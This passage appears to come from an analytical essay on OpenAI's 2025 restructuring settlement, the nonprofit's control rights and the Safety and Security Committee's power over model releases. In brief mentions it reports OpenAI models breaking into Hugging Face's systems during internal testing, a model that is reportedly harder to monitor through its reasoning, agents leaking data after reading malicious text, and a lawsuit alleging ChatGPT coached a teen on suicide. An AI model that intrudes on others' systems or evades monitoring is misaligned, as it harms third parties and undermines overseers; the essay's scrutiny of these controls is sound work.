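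Bonta got a promise that OpenAI would keep its headquarters in California, and he announced it in the same sentence as the safety concessions. The promise helps his successors, who will find it easier to supervise a charity based in San Francisco than one based in Austin. But the nonprofit is meant to benefit everyone in the world, and few of them care where OpenAI pays its taxes, so an official negotiating for them all should be careful about using bargaining power to protect local jobs.

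Delaware had local interests too, because some of its revenue comes from companies that incorporate there. In a statement from his office, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025), Governor Matt Meyer said he was proud that OpenAI would continue to call the state home. Senator Chris Coons, in his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), praised the deal for reinforcing Delaware's position in corporate governance. Neither man spoke for Jennings, and there is no sign that she traded safety for incorporation fees. But elected officials in both states had good reasons to want OpenAI to stay and be satisfied.

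### From the September letter to the signing

In early September 2025 the two offices met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware. The Associated Press' *Attorney generals warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) reported that Bonta and Jennings followed up on 5 September with a public letter expressing "serious concerns" about the safety of ChatGPT, especially for children and teenagers. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, had sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son on how to take his own life.

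A week earlier, 44 attorneys general had warned OpenAI and other technology companies about the safety of children who use chatbots. Unlike the others, Bonta and Jennings could hold OpenAI to its charitable mission. They wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by" that mission and that their offices would require and enforce it, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

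The attorneys general made OpenAI's conduct as a product developer part of the restructuring talks, at a time when the company badly needed their cooperation. They could have left the matter to their consumer protection lawyers and discussed only shares and voting rights. In the California memorandum, OpenAI promised to keep reducing risks to teenagers. On 27 October, the day of the memorandum, it also announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in mental health crises, though it may have made them because of the Raine lawsuit and the bad publicity.

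OpenAI gave formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office signed the memorandum 17 days after the first notice and 14 days after the second, sooner than the usual 20 days. It could move so quickly because it had done most of the work before the notices arrived. If it had waited for them, it would have had less than three weeks to understand OpenAI's complicated corporate structure while investors waited for their shares.

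Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed for California, and Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel, signed for OpenAI. The next day, Delaware issued its statement and the deal closed.

Bonta agreed not to object, which is a weaker commitment than approval. His promise depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, including its representation that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. He also reserved all his rights, and the memorandum has no effect on other litigation. If OpenAI had hidden something important, he could argue that his promise no longer held. In practice, he would struggle to undo a transaction after investors had put in billions of dollars relying on it.

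### Settling or suing

When the two attorneys general announced the deal, they defended it mainly by citing the concessions they had won. Bonta said these would ensure that charitable assets went to their intended purpose and that OpenAI would prioritize safety. Jennings, who called the negotiation "long and intensive", said the commitments would let OpenAI remain "a global innovator" while reinforcing the guardrails on its technology.

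In Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the result "a hastily arranged deal" that could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct". Delaware's review took more than a year, so "hastily" is unfair. Other critics had better arguments. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, who had signed the April petition, told CalMatters that the nonprofit was still under the influence of the company it was supposed to oversee. A July 2026 commentary in Fortune (2026) still accused OpenAI of breaking both the law and its promise to the public.

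Much of this disagreement depends on whether the settlement is compared with the December 2024 plan or with the structure OpenAI already had. OpenAI first asked for far more than it got, and some of what it then "conceded" had already belonged to the charity. Not For Private Gain argued that the final deal plainly did not advance the charitable mission.

The nonprofit's stake also rose from a reported $30 billion to $130 billion, but part of that increase came from OpenAI's value rising to about $500 billion over the same period, not from the negotiations. At that valuation, the 9% to 19% stake that the press had reported in January would have been worth between $45 billion and $95 billion. The rest of the increase, between $35 billion and $85 billion, came from the nonprofit getting a larger share of the company. Musk's bid may have helped to raise the price as much as Moelis did.

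Had the attorneys general sued over the December plan, they would have had a strong case, because the nonprofit was about to give up the control it needed to carry out its purpose. After May their case was weaker. OpenAI could have told a judge that the nonprofit was keeping control, that it would receive an enormous stake, and that its directors had considered the matter for a year. The attorneys general would have had to argue about how much control was enough and how much the caps were worth. They might also have lost on jurisdiction, which would have weakened California's position in every later dispute with OpenAI.

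Winning in court would also have had limits. Blocking the recapitalization would have left the old structure in place, and under that structure the nonprofit's board had full legal control of the company but had already failed to enforce a major decision. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported him, and he soon returned as chief executive. Even if the attorneys general had preserved nonprofit control, the board might still have been afraid to use it.

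On control and safety, then, I would not expect a lawsuit to have produced clearly better results than the settlement.

The settlement is harder to defend on openness. The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners had asked for fact-finding, discovery and forensic accounting, and a trial would have put much of that evidence on the public record. The settlement left the terms of the warrant and the old profit caps undisclosed, along with the September 2024 document that defines the Safety and Security Committee's powers. Publishing them would have harmed OpenAI much less than a delay to $19 billion of funding, and the attorneys general would never have more bargaining power than they had that October.

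Besides the two officials' agreement not to sue, OpenAI gained an argument against Musk's challenge to the recapitalization. MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition* reports that OpenAI accused him of trying to "usurp" the authority of the attorneys general who had approved it. Bonta had been careful to promise only that he would not object, but OpenAI could still present his signature to a court as the state's approval.

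## The conditions on nonprofit control

Eleven of the 28 numbered paragraphs in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) deal with the nonprofit's control of the business. The Delaware statement matches them almost point for point, but it has no equivalent of paragraph 6, which covers the Foundation's charitable assets in California.

OpenAI also wrote some of these terms into OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document. Those terms have more force, because a court can treat a share issue or board vote that violates the certificate as invalid. If a term appears only in the memorandum, the attorney general has to persuade a judge to enforce OpenAI's promise.

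### Appointing and removing directors

Paragraph 2 gives the Foundation the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors as long as it holds the Class N stock. It also gives the Foundation the "power and authority" to remove them, but omits the word "sole". The Delaware Department of Justice made the same distinction in its summary. OpenAI says only that the Foundation "can replace directors at any time".

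The missing word matters because OpenAI Group's shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain, which cites the certificate. The other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, while the Foundation needs only a vote of its own board to remove directors.

The outcome of a shareholder vote depends on which shares count. Not For Private Gain assumes that the Foundation's ordinary shares do, but OpenAI Group has several classes of stock. Donovan, in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, reports 17,870,000,001 authorized common shares and about 5.5 billion authorized preferred shares. The final single share in the common total is probably the Class N stock, which Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, call "a special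 share". The California memorandum's reference to Class B stock suggests that its holders have some vote on directors. If only Class B holders can vote on removals, the outcome depends on the Foundation's share of that class, which may differ from its share of the company.

For a rough calculation, assume that every ordinary share has one vote and that a removal needs two-thirds of them all. At the recapitalization the Foundation held 26% and everyone else held 74%. If the Foundation opposed a removal, the others would have had to find votes equal to 66.7% of all the shares, or about 90% of what they owned (66.7 ÷ 74). They need less agreement as the Foundation's stake shrinks:

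| Foundation's stake | Share of the other votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| 33.3% | 100% |
| 26% | 90% |
| 23% | 87% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 0% | 67% |

The Foundation's current stake is probably nearer 23% than the 26% that Aguilar and Bracy still gave in July 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the stake at close to $200 billion, a little over 23% of the $852 billion valuation that CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* had given for OpenAI. New investors diluted the stake only slightly in November, when OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). OpenAI Group would have to issue roughly $190 billion of new shares at that price to bring the stake down to 20%.

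If the Foundation sells shares to pay for its grants, it could sooner lose the votes that protect its chosen directors. Aguilar and Bracy point out that it could sell all its ordinary shares and keep the Class N stock. Two-thirds of the other shareholders could then remove those directors, and the Foundation would have no votes to stop them.

Shareholders could not assemble a majority of 87% or 90% in most disputes. At the recapitalization, the other investors and employees could not have removed anyone without Microsoft's 27%. With Microsoft's support, they would have needed about 84% of their own shares. The 2023 dispute suggests that such a majority could form. Employees sided with Altman against the nonprofit's board, and Verfassungsblog (2026) attributes the board's defeat to pressure from Microsoft. Shareholders are most likely to unite like this when the Foundation threatens the value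 of everyone's shares, for example by holding back an important model.

Even then, the other shareholders could not take over OpenAI Group's board. They could remove up to three of its nine directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. The removed directors would also keep their seats on the Foundation's board, where OpenAI Group's shareholders have no vote. The more realistic danger is that directors who know investors can remove them will be slower to put the mission first.

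OpenAI also made it harder to fire its chief executive, according to court documents from Musk's lawsuit reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, found that the October 2025 bylaws require a two-thirds vote of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. Altman is the only employee among the nine directors, so six of the other eight would have to vote to remove him.

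The Foundation could get around this by first replacing directors who supported Altman. It can still make the final decision, but removing him would take two steps instead of the one the 2023 board needed, and his supporters would have more time to organize.

### The mission and the OpenAI Charter

Paragraph 3 requires OpenAI Group to have the same mission as the Foundation, and the Foundation's mission to stay as it was "as of the Recapitalization". That phrase leaves open whether the Foundation's mission may change later. But the Foundation could hardly change its mission alone, because the two missions must match, and it must give the California Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to a new mission for OpenAI Group.

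Paragraph 4 concerns the OpenAI Charter, a short 2018 statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI was worried that a late race to AGI would leave no time for safety precautions. Not For Private Gain quotes a Financial Times interview in which a lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

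Paragraph 4 only obliges OpenAI Group to publish the Charter, which it describes as the principles the company "will use". Delaware's summary is a little stronger because it lists using those principles among OpenAI's commitments. Neither state's notice requirement covers changes to the Charter. Not For Private Gain argues that the Charter's promise to stop and assist would legally bind OpenAI Group only if it were in the certificate, and OpenAI has not put it there.

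If a competitor with a good safety record seemed to be a few months from AGI, OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether it was close enough and "value-aligned", and they could answer no with little legal risk. If they answered yes, OpenAI Group's directors would have to give up much of what their investors had paid for. The directors could ignore that loss only if the decision counted as a safety and security issue, on which the mission alone matters. The Charter's passage on the danger of a race supports treating it as one, but an attorney general would still struggle to persuade a judge to make OpenAI help a competitor.

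The Charter is more useful as evidence of what the mission means. OpenAI could fulfill its mission even if someone else built AGI, although *Not For Private Gain* notes that the company sometimes describes its mission as building AGI. If directors argued that they had to release a model early because the mission required OpenAI to win, Bonta or Jennings could cite the Charter's promise to let someone else win in some circumstances.

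### Decisions that need the Foundation's consent

Paragraph 7 gives the Foundation six vetoes for as long as it holds the Class N stock. OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

- change the company's corporate governance guidelines
- change the mission in the company's certificate
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- issue or create other shares that can vote on the election of directors, with some exceptions for Class B stock
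- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N stock

These vetoes protect the Foundation well against attempts to take away its control. Investors could not, for example, create a new class of shares that elected half the board. But Paragraph 7 gives the Foundation no veto over how OpenAI Group runs its business, including its lobbying campaigns, its military contracts and its choice of chief executive. To block a contract, the Foundation would have to replace the directors who approved it, unless the Safety and Security Committee could treat the contract as a safety matter.

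The Class B exceptions let OpenAI Group issue Class B stock for an acquisition without the Foundation's consent. If those shares carry a vote on removing directors, a large enough acquisition would weaken the Foundation's ability to protect its directors. The exceptions do not seem to cover a sale of new voting shares to the public, so the Foundation would probably have to approve a stock market listing that included one. Not For Private Gain wants the Foundation to publish any approvals it gives for a listing.

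The attorneys general will get advance notice of only some decisions subject to these vetoes. The 21-day notice rule covers a change of control, a new mission and a material reduction in the Class N rights. It does not cover the governance guidelines or a sale of material assets that leaves control of the company unchanged, so the Foundation could approve either without telling Bonta or Jennings first.

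### Access to research and staff

Paragraph 13 is unusually favorable to the Foundation. Under the Support and Services Agreement, OpenAI Group must provide, free of charge, the research, models, intellectual property and staff that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The agreement lasts until the Foundation consents in writing to end it.

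This could help a great deal with safety. The Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time directors, who cannot test a model themselves. Through the Foundation, they could borrow a team of OpenAI's researchers for a month, give them an unreleased model, and ask them to repeat the tests that worried the committee most. OpenAI Group's managers could object that they needed those researchers for a product launch, but could not refuse if the Foundation's board insisted.

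Borrowed researchers would still be OpenAI Group's employees and would go back to the managers whose work they had just checked, so some might soften their criticism. The Foundation could avoid this by hiring its own experts and using paragraph 13 only to get them access, although any arrangement has to preserve the value of OpenAI's intellectual property.

The Foundation's board also has to be willing to insist, but nine of its eleven members sit on the board of the company that would lose the researchers.

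### Directors who sit on both boards

This overlap is the conditions' main design flaw, although they do clarify what the Foundation's directors owe the public. Under paragraph 5, the directors must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission", with loyalty and care as Delaware law defines them, and under paragraph 6 they must see that the Foundation carries out its charitable purpose. Delaware law already required most of this, but OpenAI has now acknowledged in writing that the directors owe duties to the charity's public beneficiaries, so it could not easily deny this in a dispute with California.

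The usual reply to worries about overlapping boards is that a director's duties depend on the role in which they are acting. A director voting at a Foundation meeting owes loyalty to the mission, even if they also sit on the company's board, and a court would judge the vote by that standard. Parent companies routinely put their own directors on the boards of their subsidiaries. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission in either role, so their duties don't conflict.

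Sharing directors also keeps the Foundation informed. When the nonprofit's board fired Altman in 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, which had hindered its work, as Fan and Nguyen recount in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. Directors who attend OpenAI Group's meetings are harder to mislead. But Kolter, as an observer, receives the same information, so the Foundation does not need nine shared directors to stay informed.

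The comparison with parent companies is also weaker than it looks. A typical parent owns all or most of its subsidiary and wants it to make money. The Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group, and its goals are supposed to differ from those of the investors who own the rest.

If OpenAI Group's board approved a campaign against a law requiring outside testing of its models, the decision would probably be lawful even if the directors had weighed the law's cost to investors. The mission-only rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, which Not For Private Gain calls regrettable. The Foundation's board should then ask whether those directors are serving the mission, and replace them if they are not. But nine of the eleven people on the Foundation's board would be judging themselves, because they also sit on the Group's board. The law allows them to vote themselves off the Group's board,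 but it would be naive to rely on them to do so.

Paragraph 14 is the attorneys general's main attempt to deal with this. It required a second director, besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the recapitalization. The two states worded this differently. Delaware's summary requires at least two Foundation-only directors, and Kolter and Christiano, who joined in September 2026, meet that requirement. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director", which could mean that somebody already on the board in October 2025 had to leave OpenAI Group's board. Christiano's appointment would not satisfy that reading, though it seems to achieve what Bonta wanted.

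Two independent-minded directors can ask awkward questions and record their objections in the minutes, which an attorney general could later demand to see, but they cannot outvote the other nine. A better condition would have required six Foundation-only directors out of eleven. If OpenAI would not accept that, the attorneys general could have asked for a committee of Foundation-only directors to decide on removals from OpenAI Group's board and on the six vetoes. The Foundation would then have kept its well-informed shared directors without letting them judge themselves.

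Paragraphs 15 and 16 require most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company must also have committees on audit and risk, compensation, and nominations and governance, all made up entirely of independent directors. These rules stop Altman from sitting on the committee that sets his pay. They will also be useful if OpenAI lists its shares. US stock exchanges generally require a majority of independent directors but exempt companies in which one holder controls the board's election, as the Foundation does, so the conditions would still require an independent majority if OpenAI used that exemption.

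Independent directors traditionally protect shareholders from managers, but the public also needs protection from the shareholders. A director can be independent of Altman and still care a great deal about the share price. OpenAI Group's board decides which of its own members are independent. Not For Private Gain found that a majority of the directors had business ties to OpenAI or interests in the AI sector that could affect their judgment, including some who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

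Paragraph 21 requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties in each role. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so the company helps train the directors who oversee it. The stated purpose is to ensure that directors' duties "are to the mission, not to private or other interests". That is correct for the Foundation, but on most matters OpenAI Group's directors must also consider investors' private interests. Training is an inexpensive way to help a conscientious director notice conflicts, but it doesn't remove them.

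### What the nonprofit kept, gained and lost

The conditions look generous or disappointing depending on what one compares them with. The table is based on Not For Private Gain's comparison:

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Management control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors, can remove them, has six vetoes and must approve safety decisions |
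| Promise to stop and assist | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, through the Charter |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's ordinary stake | About 2% | Reportedly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus the warrant |
| Profits above the caps | All go to the nonprofit | None | None |

The result matches or improves on the December 2024 plan in every row. Compared with the structure OpenAI already had, the nonprofit gained a much larger ordinary stake but lost authority.

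Under the old structure, the for-profit's operating agreement put the mission above everything else, as Not For Private Gain explained to the attorneys general in May 2025. OpenAI's managers therefore had to put the mission first when setting prices or lobbying, as well as when testing models.

The nonprofit also exchanged a claim on extreme profits for a larger share of ordinary ones. The exact caps are still secret, but a simplified example shows what changed. Suppose that the nonprofit would have received 2% of the first $1 trillion in profits and everything after that:

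| Total profits | Nonprofit's share with caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $1.3 trillion | $320 billion | $338 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.02 trillion | $780 billion |

The old arrangement becomes better for the nonprofit once total profits are about 1.3 times the level at which the caps take effect, whatever that level is. The example leaves out dilution, which would reduce the Foundation's share, and the warrant, which could increase it.

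Bret Taylor, the chair of both boards, defended the change in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), arguing that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is reasonable, because profits above the caps might have come too late to pay for research on the risks of AI. But the Foundation has been slow to use the advantage, giving away about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). And if AGI does produce the enormous fortune the caps were meant for, investors will keep much more of it than they would have under the caps.

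Nothing replaces the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit's board would have decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and could then have chosen not to sell it. Under the October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, an independent panel of experts must verify any OpenAI announcement that it has reached AGI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first. It keeps some commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, even after AGI.

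An outside panel makes it harder for OpenAI to announce AGI early for commercial reasons. But the panel only checks whether OpenAI has built AGI and does not control what OpenAI does with it. The Foundation can use the Safety and Security Committee to stop the release of an AGI system that it considers dangerous. If the system were safe but likely to make a few companies extremely rich at everyone else's expense, the Foundation could only try to replace OpenAI Group's directors, even though its mission is for AGI to benefit everyone.

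## The conditions on safety decisions

In most of OpenAI Group's business, the Foundation can only choose and replace the people in charge, but on safety it can also overrule them. Paragraphs 8 to 12 of the California Attorney General's memorandum set out how this power works, and paragraphs 6 to 10 of the Delaware statement match them. Both sets of paragraphs depend on two documents that OpenAI has not published: a 2024 board resolution that defines the powers of the Safety and Security Committee, and a contract that applies those powers to OpenAI Group.

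### The mission-only rule

Paragraph 8 describes a provision in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation that requires the company's directors to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues. They must disregard everything else, including shareholders' profits.

Suppose OpenAI Group has a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and tests suggest criminals could use it to attack hospitals. Another month of work would remove most of the danger but cost $500 million in sales. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the sales against the risk of attacks and release the model now. OpenAI Group's directors have to ignore the $500 million and consider only whether humanity would be better off with the model now or in a month.

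Directors do not have to choose the safest option. The mission is for AGI to benefit everyone, and a director could honestly believe that an early release would do more good than harm because hospitals could use the model to find and fix their own flaws. A director could also argue that OpenAI needs the $500 million to pay for research that serves the mission. Accepting this argument would defeat the purpose of the rule, since almost any profit could count as money for the mission. An attorney general would have a good answer to the argument, but paragraph 8 does not explicitly rule it out.

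The rule also depends on what the mission is. OpenAI's nonprofit changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and removed the last references to safety from its 2025 form, according to Fortune (2026). This probably has little legal effect, because the conditions refer to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate, not its tax forms. The Delaware Department of Justice still describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. The OpenAI Charter lists both long-term safety and technical leadership among its principles, so a director could cite it in favor of either caution or speed.

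Not For Private Gain warned in May 2025 that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate changed the usual rules. The certificate now changes those rules for safety decisions. An investor might argue that it cannot, because section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires directors of public benefit corporations to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The memorandum seems to anticipate this argument, since it describes the provision as consistent with section 141(a) of the same law, which allows a certificate to change how a board manages a company. No court appears to have decided which section would prevail.

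A bigger weakness is that paragraph 8 covers only OpenAI Group's board and members of the Safety and Security Committee. Employees make many of the most important safety decisions, such as how to test an unreleased model, whether to supervise it during the test, and how soon to resume after something goes wrong. Many employees own shares in the company. The directors could apply the mission-only rule to employees through company policy, but the conditions do not require them to.

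An attorney general would also struggle to prove that directors had broken the rule, since few directors would record that they had considered the share price. Not For Private Gain proposed that the attorneys general require the committee to record its reasons for important decisions, such as whether to approve a release. The California memorandum contains no such requirement.

### The Safety and Security Committee

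OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024, when the company had a poor reputation for safety. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, had recently left and accused it of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favor of "shiny products", as Morris (2024) recounted in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. The original committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was a member, so he was advising the board on his own company's safety. Five senior technical employees were also members, including the chief scientist and the head of security.

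The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices and recommended, among other things, independent governance. On 15 September 2024, the nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers in a unanimous written consent, a resolution that all the directors sign without a meeting. OpenAI announced the changes the next day. Altman left the committee, and Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman.

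The public has to rely on OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) for an idea of what the consent contains. OpenAI's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee would approve the company's safety framework. It could also, "along with the full board", delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. That could mean either that the committee and the board can each delay a release or that the committee needs the board's agreement. The consent may make this clear, but the memorandum quotes only one phrase from it, about overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment".

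Paragraph 9 keeps the committee inside the Foundation and preserves its powers under the consent. Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit managed the business, so a committee of its board could tell the company what to do. The Foundation now appoints the directors of a separate company, but that alone does not give the Foundation's committee authority over the company. Paragraph 9 therefore required the Foundation and OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

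OpenAI must promptly send this contract, and any material amendments, to the California Attorney General, so Bonta's office should be able to check what the approval right involves. Outsiders cannot check because, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not disclosed anything about the contract as of September 2026, including whether it was still in force.

The wording of paragraph 9 allows a weak contract. With an ordinary approval right, OpenAI Group would have to wait until the committee agreed. An "effective" approval right could be looser, such as a rule that the company may go ahead if the committee does not object within a week. The right must also be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". If the committee had reviewed only major releases, OpenAI Group could argue that it didn't need approval for anything else.

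Paragraph 11 is clearer. It lets the committee require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a release, even if the model is within the applicable risk thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, sets those thresholds. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development.

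The thresholds concern capabilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. A chatbot that encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves could be below all of them, and the committee could still halt its release. The committee would also keep this power if OpenAI relaxed its thresholds to keep up with a competitor. But paragraph 11 does not oblige the committee to halt the release of a model that exceeds a threshold. If the committee allowed such a release, an attorney general would have to argue that its members had breached their duties to the mission.

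Paragraph 12 is the vaguest of the safety conditions. OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", but the paragraph sets no standard for those measures, so the company could probably comply by doing very little. The paragraph is more useful as evidence that the conditions cover everyday harms as well as catastrophes.

The conditions also give the committee's chair, Kolter, a way to find out what OpenAI Group is doing. Under paragraph 10, he can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the board regularly receives, and anything else it is told about the safety and security of AI. OpenAI Group's directors therefore can't discuss a risky release without his knowledge. But if a research team hides a worrying test result from the board, Kolter will not see it either.

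Only the committee's chair has to stay off OpenAI Group's board, and in October 2025 the other three members all sat on it. The conditions do not set the committee's size or voting rules, so they do not prevent the members who sit on both boards from outvoting the chair.

### A release, step by step

Suppose OpenAI Group wants to release the model that is good at finding software flaws. OpenAI's published documents suggest that the decision would go roughly like this:

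1. OpenAI Group's staff test the model against the thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework*.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from inside OpenAI, recommends safeguards. It might suggest offering the model only to approved security companies at first.
3. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.
4. The leadership briefs the Safety and Security Committee on the test results and the safeguards.
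5. The committee approves the release, asks for more information, requires stronger safeguards or halts the release.

OpenAI can also hold back a model without an order from the committee. It apparently did so with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI Group's board might also vote on a release, and the mission-only rule would then apply to its directors.

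The committee gets involved late, and most of its information comes from people who have already decided they want to release the model. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI did promise the committee "regular engagement" with the company's safety and security teams, which gives it some chance to hear about problems that management has left out. The attorneys general have no role in any of the five steps. OpenAI doesn't have to tell them that a release is coming or that the committee has tried to stop one.

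Suppose the committee halts the release because it thinks criminals could easily steal the approved companies' passwords, and OpenAI Group's managers disagree. If the contract gives the committee a real approval right, the managers must either fix the problem or change the committee's mind.

They could also appeal to the Foundation's board. A board can normally overrule or reorganize its own committees, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. If the Foundation materially changed the committee's authority, it would have to give the California Attorney General advance notice, although paragraph 11 doesn't specify how many days. It would not have to give notice if it replaced two members of the committee or pressured them to approve this model.

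If OpenAI Group released the model anyway, it would breach the contract. The Foundation could go to court or replace the company's directors, and an attorney general could investigate if the Foundation did neither. OpenAI could also withdraw the model from its own servers, but that would not help a hospital that criminals had already attacked.

Kolter has described a much more cooperative process. He told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, such as the power to "request delays of model releases" until OpenAI had made certain changes. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that he would not say whether the committee had ever used these powers. In May 2026, he testified in the trial over Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking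 for more information. According to Not For Private Gain, he also testified that there had been no pushback.

This is encouraging because it shows that the committee has done more than approve management's proposals. But Kolter spoke of requesting delays, whereas paragraph 11 lets the committee require them. The difference will matter only if OpenAI Group's managers refuse a request, for example because the delay would cost the company a great deal of money.

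### What counts as a safety and security issue

The mission-only rule and the committee's approval right both apply to "safety and security", but the conditions do not define the term. Paragraph 8 comes closest to a definition by extending the mission-only rule to all actions and decisions that committee members take in that role. Not For Private Gain treats this as part of the definition. If that is correct, the committee can bring a subject under the mission-only rule just by making a decision about it. OpenAI Group could still object that the subject was unrelated to safety and that the committee had no right to decide it.

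Kolter interprets the term broadly. In his interview with the Associated Press, he included cyberattacks, biological weapons, the security of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), the effects of chatbots on people's mental health, and an AI agent that leaks data after reading malicious text online. The committee is unlikely to define its job too narrowly while he is chair, but the conditions do not require his successor to take the same view.

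Commercial decisions that affect safety are harder to classify. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI Group could call such a contract an ordinary sale, while the committee could point out that the military might use a model in ways OpenAI had not tested.

The design of a model can raise the same problem. Researchers often check for bad behavior by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to a rumor that Not For Private Gain repeated in September 2026, OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor in this way. OpenAI Group's directors can consider the savings from such a choice if it counts as engineering, but not if it counts as a safety issue. It should count as a safety issue, but the company's engineers could make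 the choice months before anyone briefs the committee on a release.

The published conditions do not specify who decides whether a disputed matter falls within the committee's remit. This omission is strange because paragraph 13 specifies who decides a less important question, which staff and resources the Foundation needs. The attorneys general could have added a sentence to paragraph 9 letting the committee decide what its remit covers, and the secret contract may contain such a sentence. If it does not, OpenAI Group could delay the committee by disputing its authority, and a court would take far longer to settle the dispute than the company would need to release the model.

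### Training, internal testing and internal use

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing them internally. A power to halt releases could not have prevented this, so it matters a great deal whether the conditions also cover what OpenAI does with a model before releasing it. The published wording suggests the following:

| Activity | Does the committee oversee it? | Can the committee stop it? |
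|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Yes, as "model development" | Probably, but the conditions do not mention it |
| Testing a model internally | Yes, as "model development" | Probably, but the conditions do not mention it |
| Use by OpenAI's own staff | Probably, as "deployment" | Uncertain |
| Release to customers | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI Group's best argument for a narrow interpretation rests on the phrase "up to and including halting the release" in paragraph 11. It could claim that halting a release is the strongest measure available to the committee, and that stopping a training run would go further. It could also cite the words "current practice" in paragraph 9 if the committee had never approved training runs before October 2025.

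The committee could reply that pausing a test until engineers repair a faulty safeguard is clearly a "mitigation measure", and that oversight of "model development" would achieve little if the committee could watch a dangerous experiment but not stop it. This is the better interpretation because it fits the purpose of the conditions and OpenAI's own documents support it.

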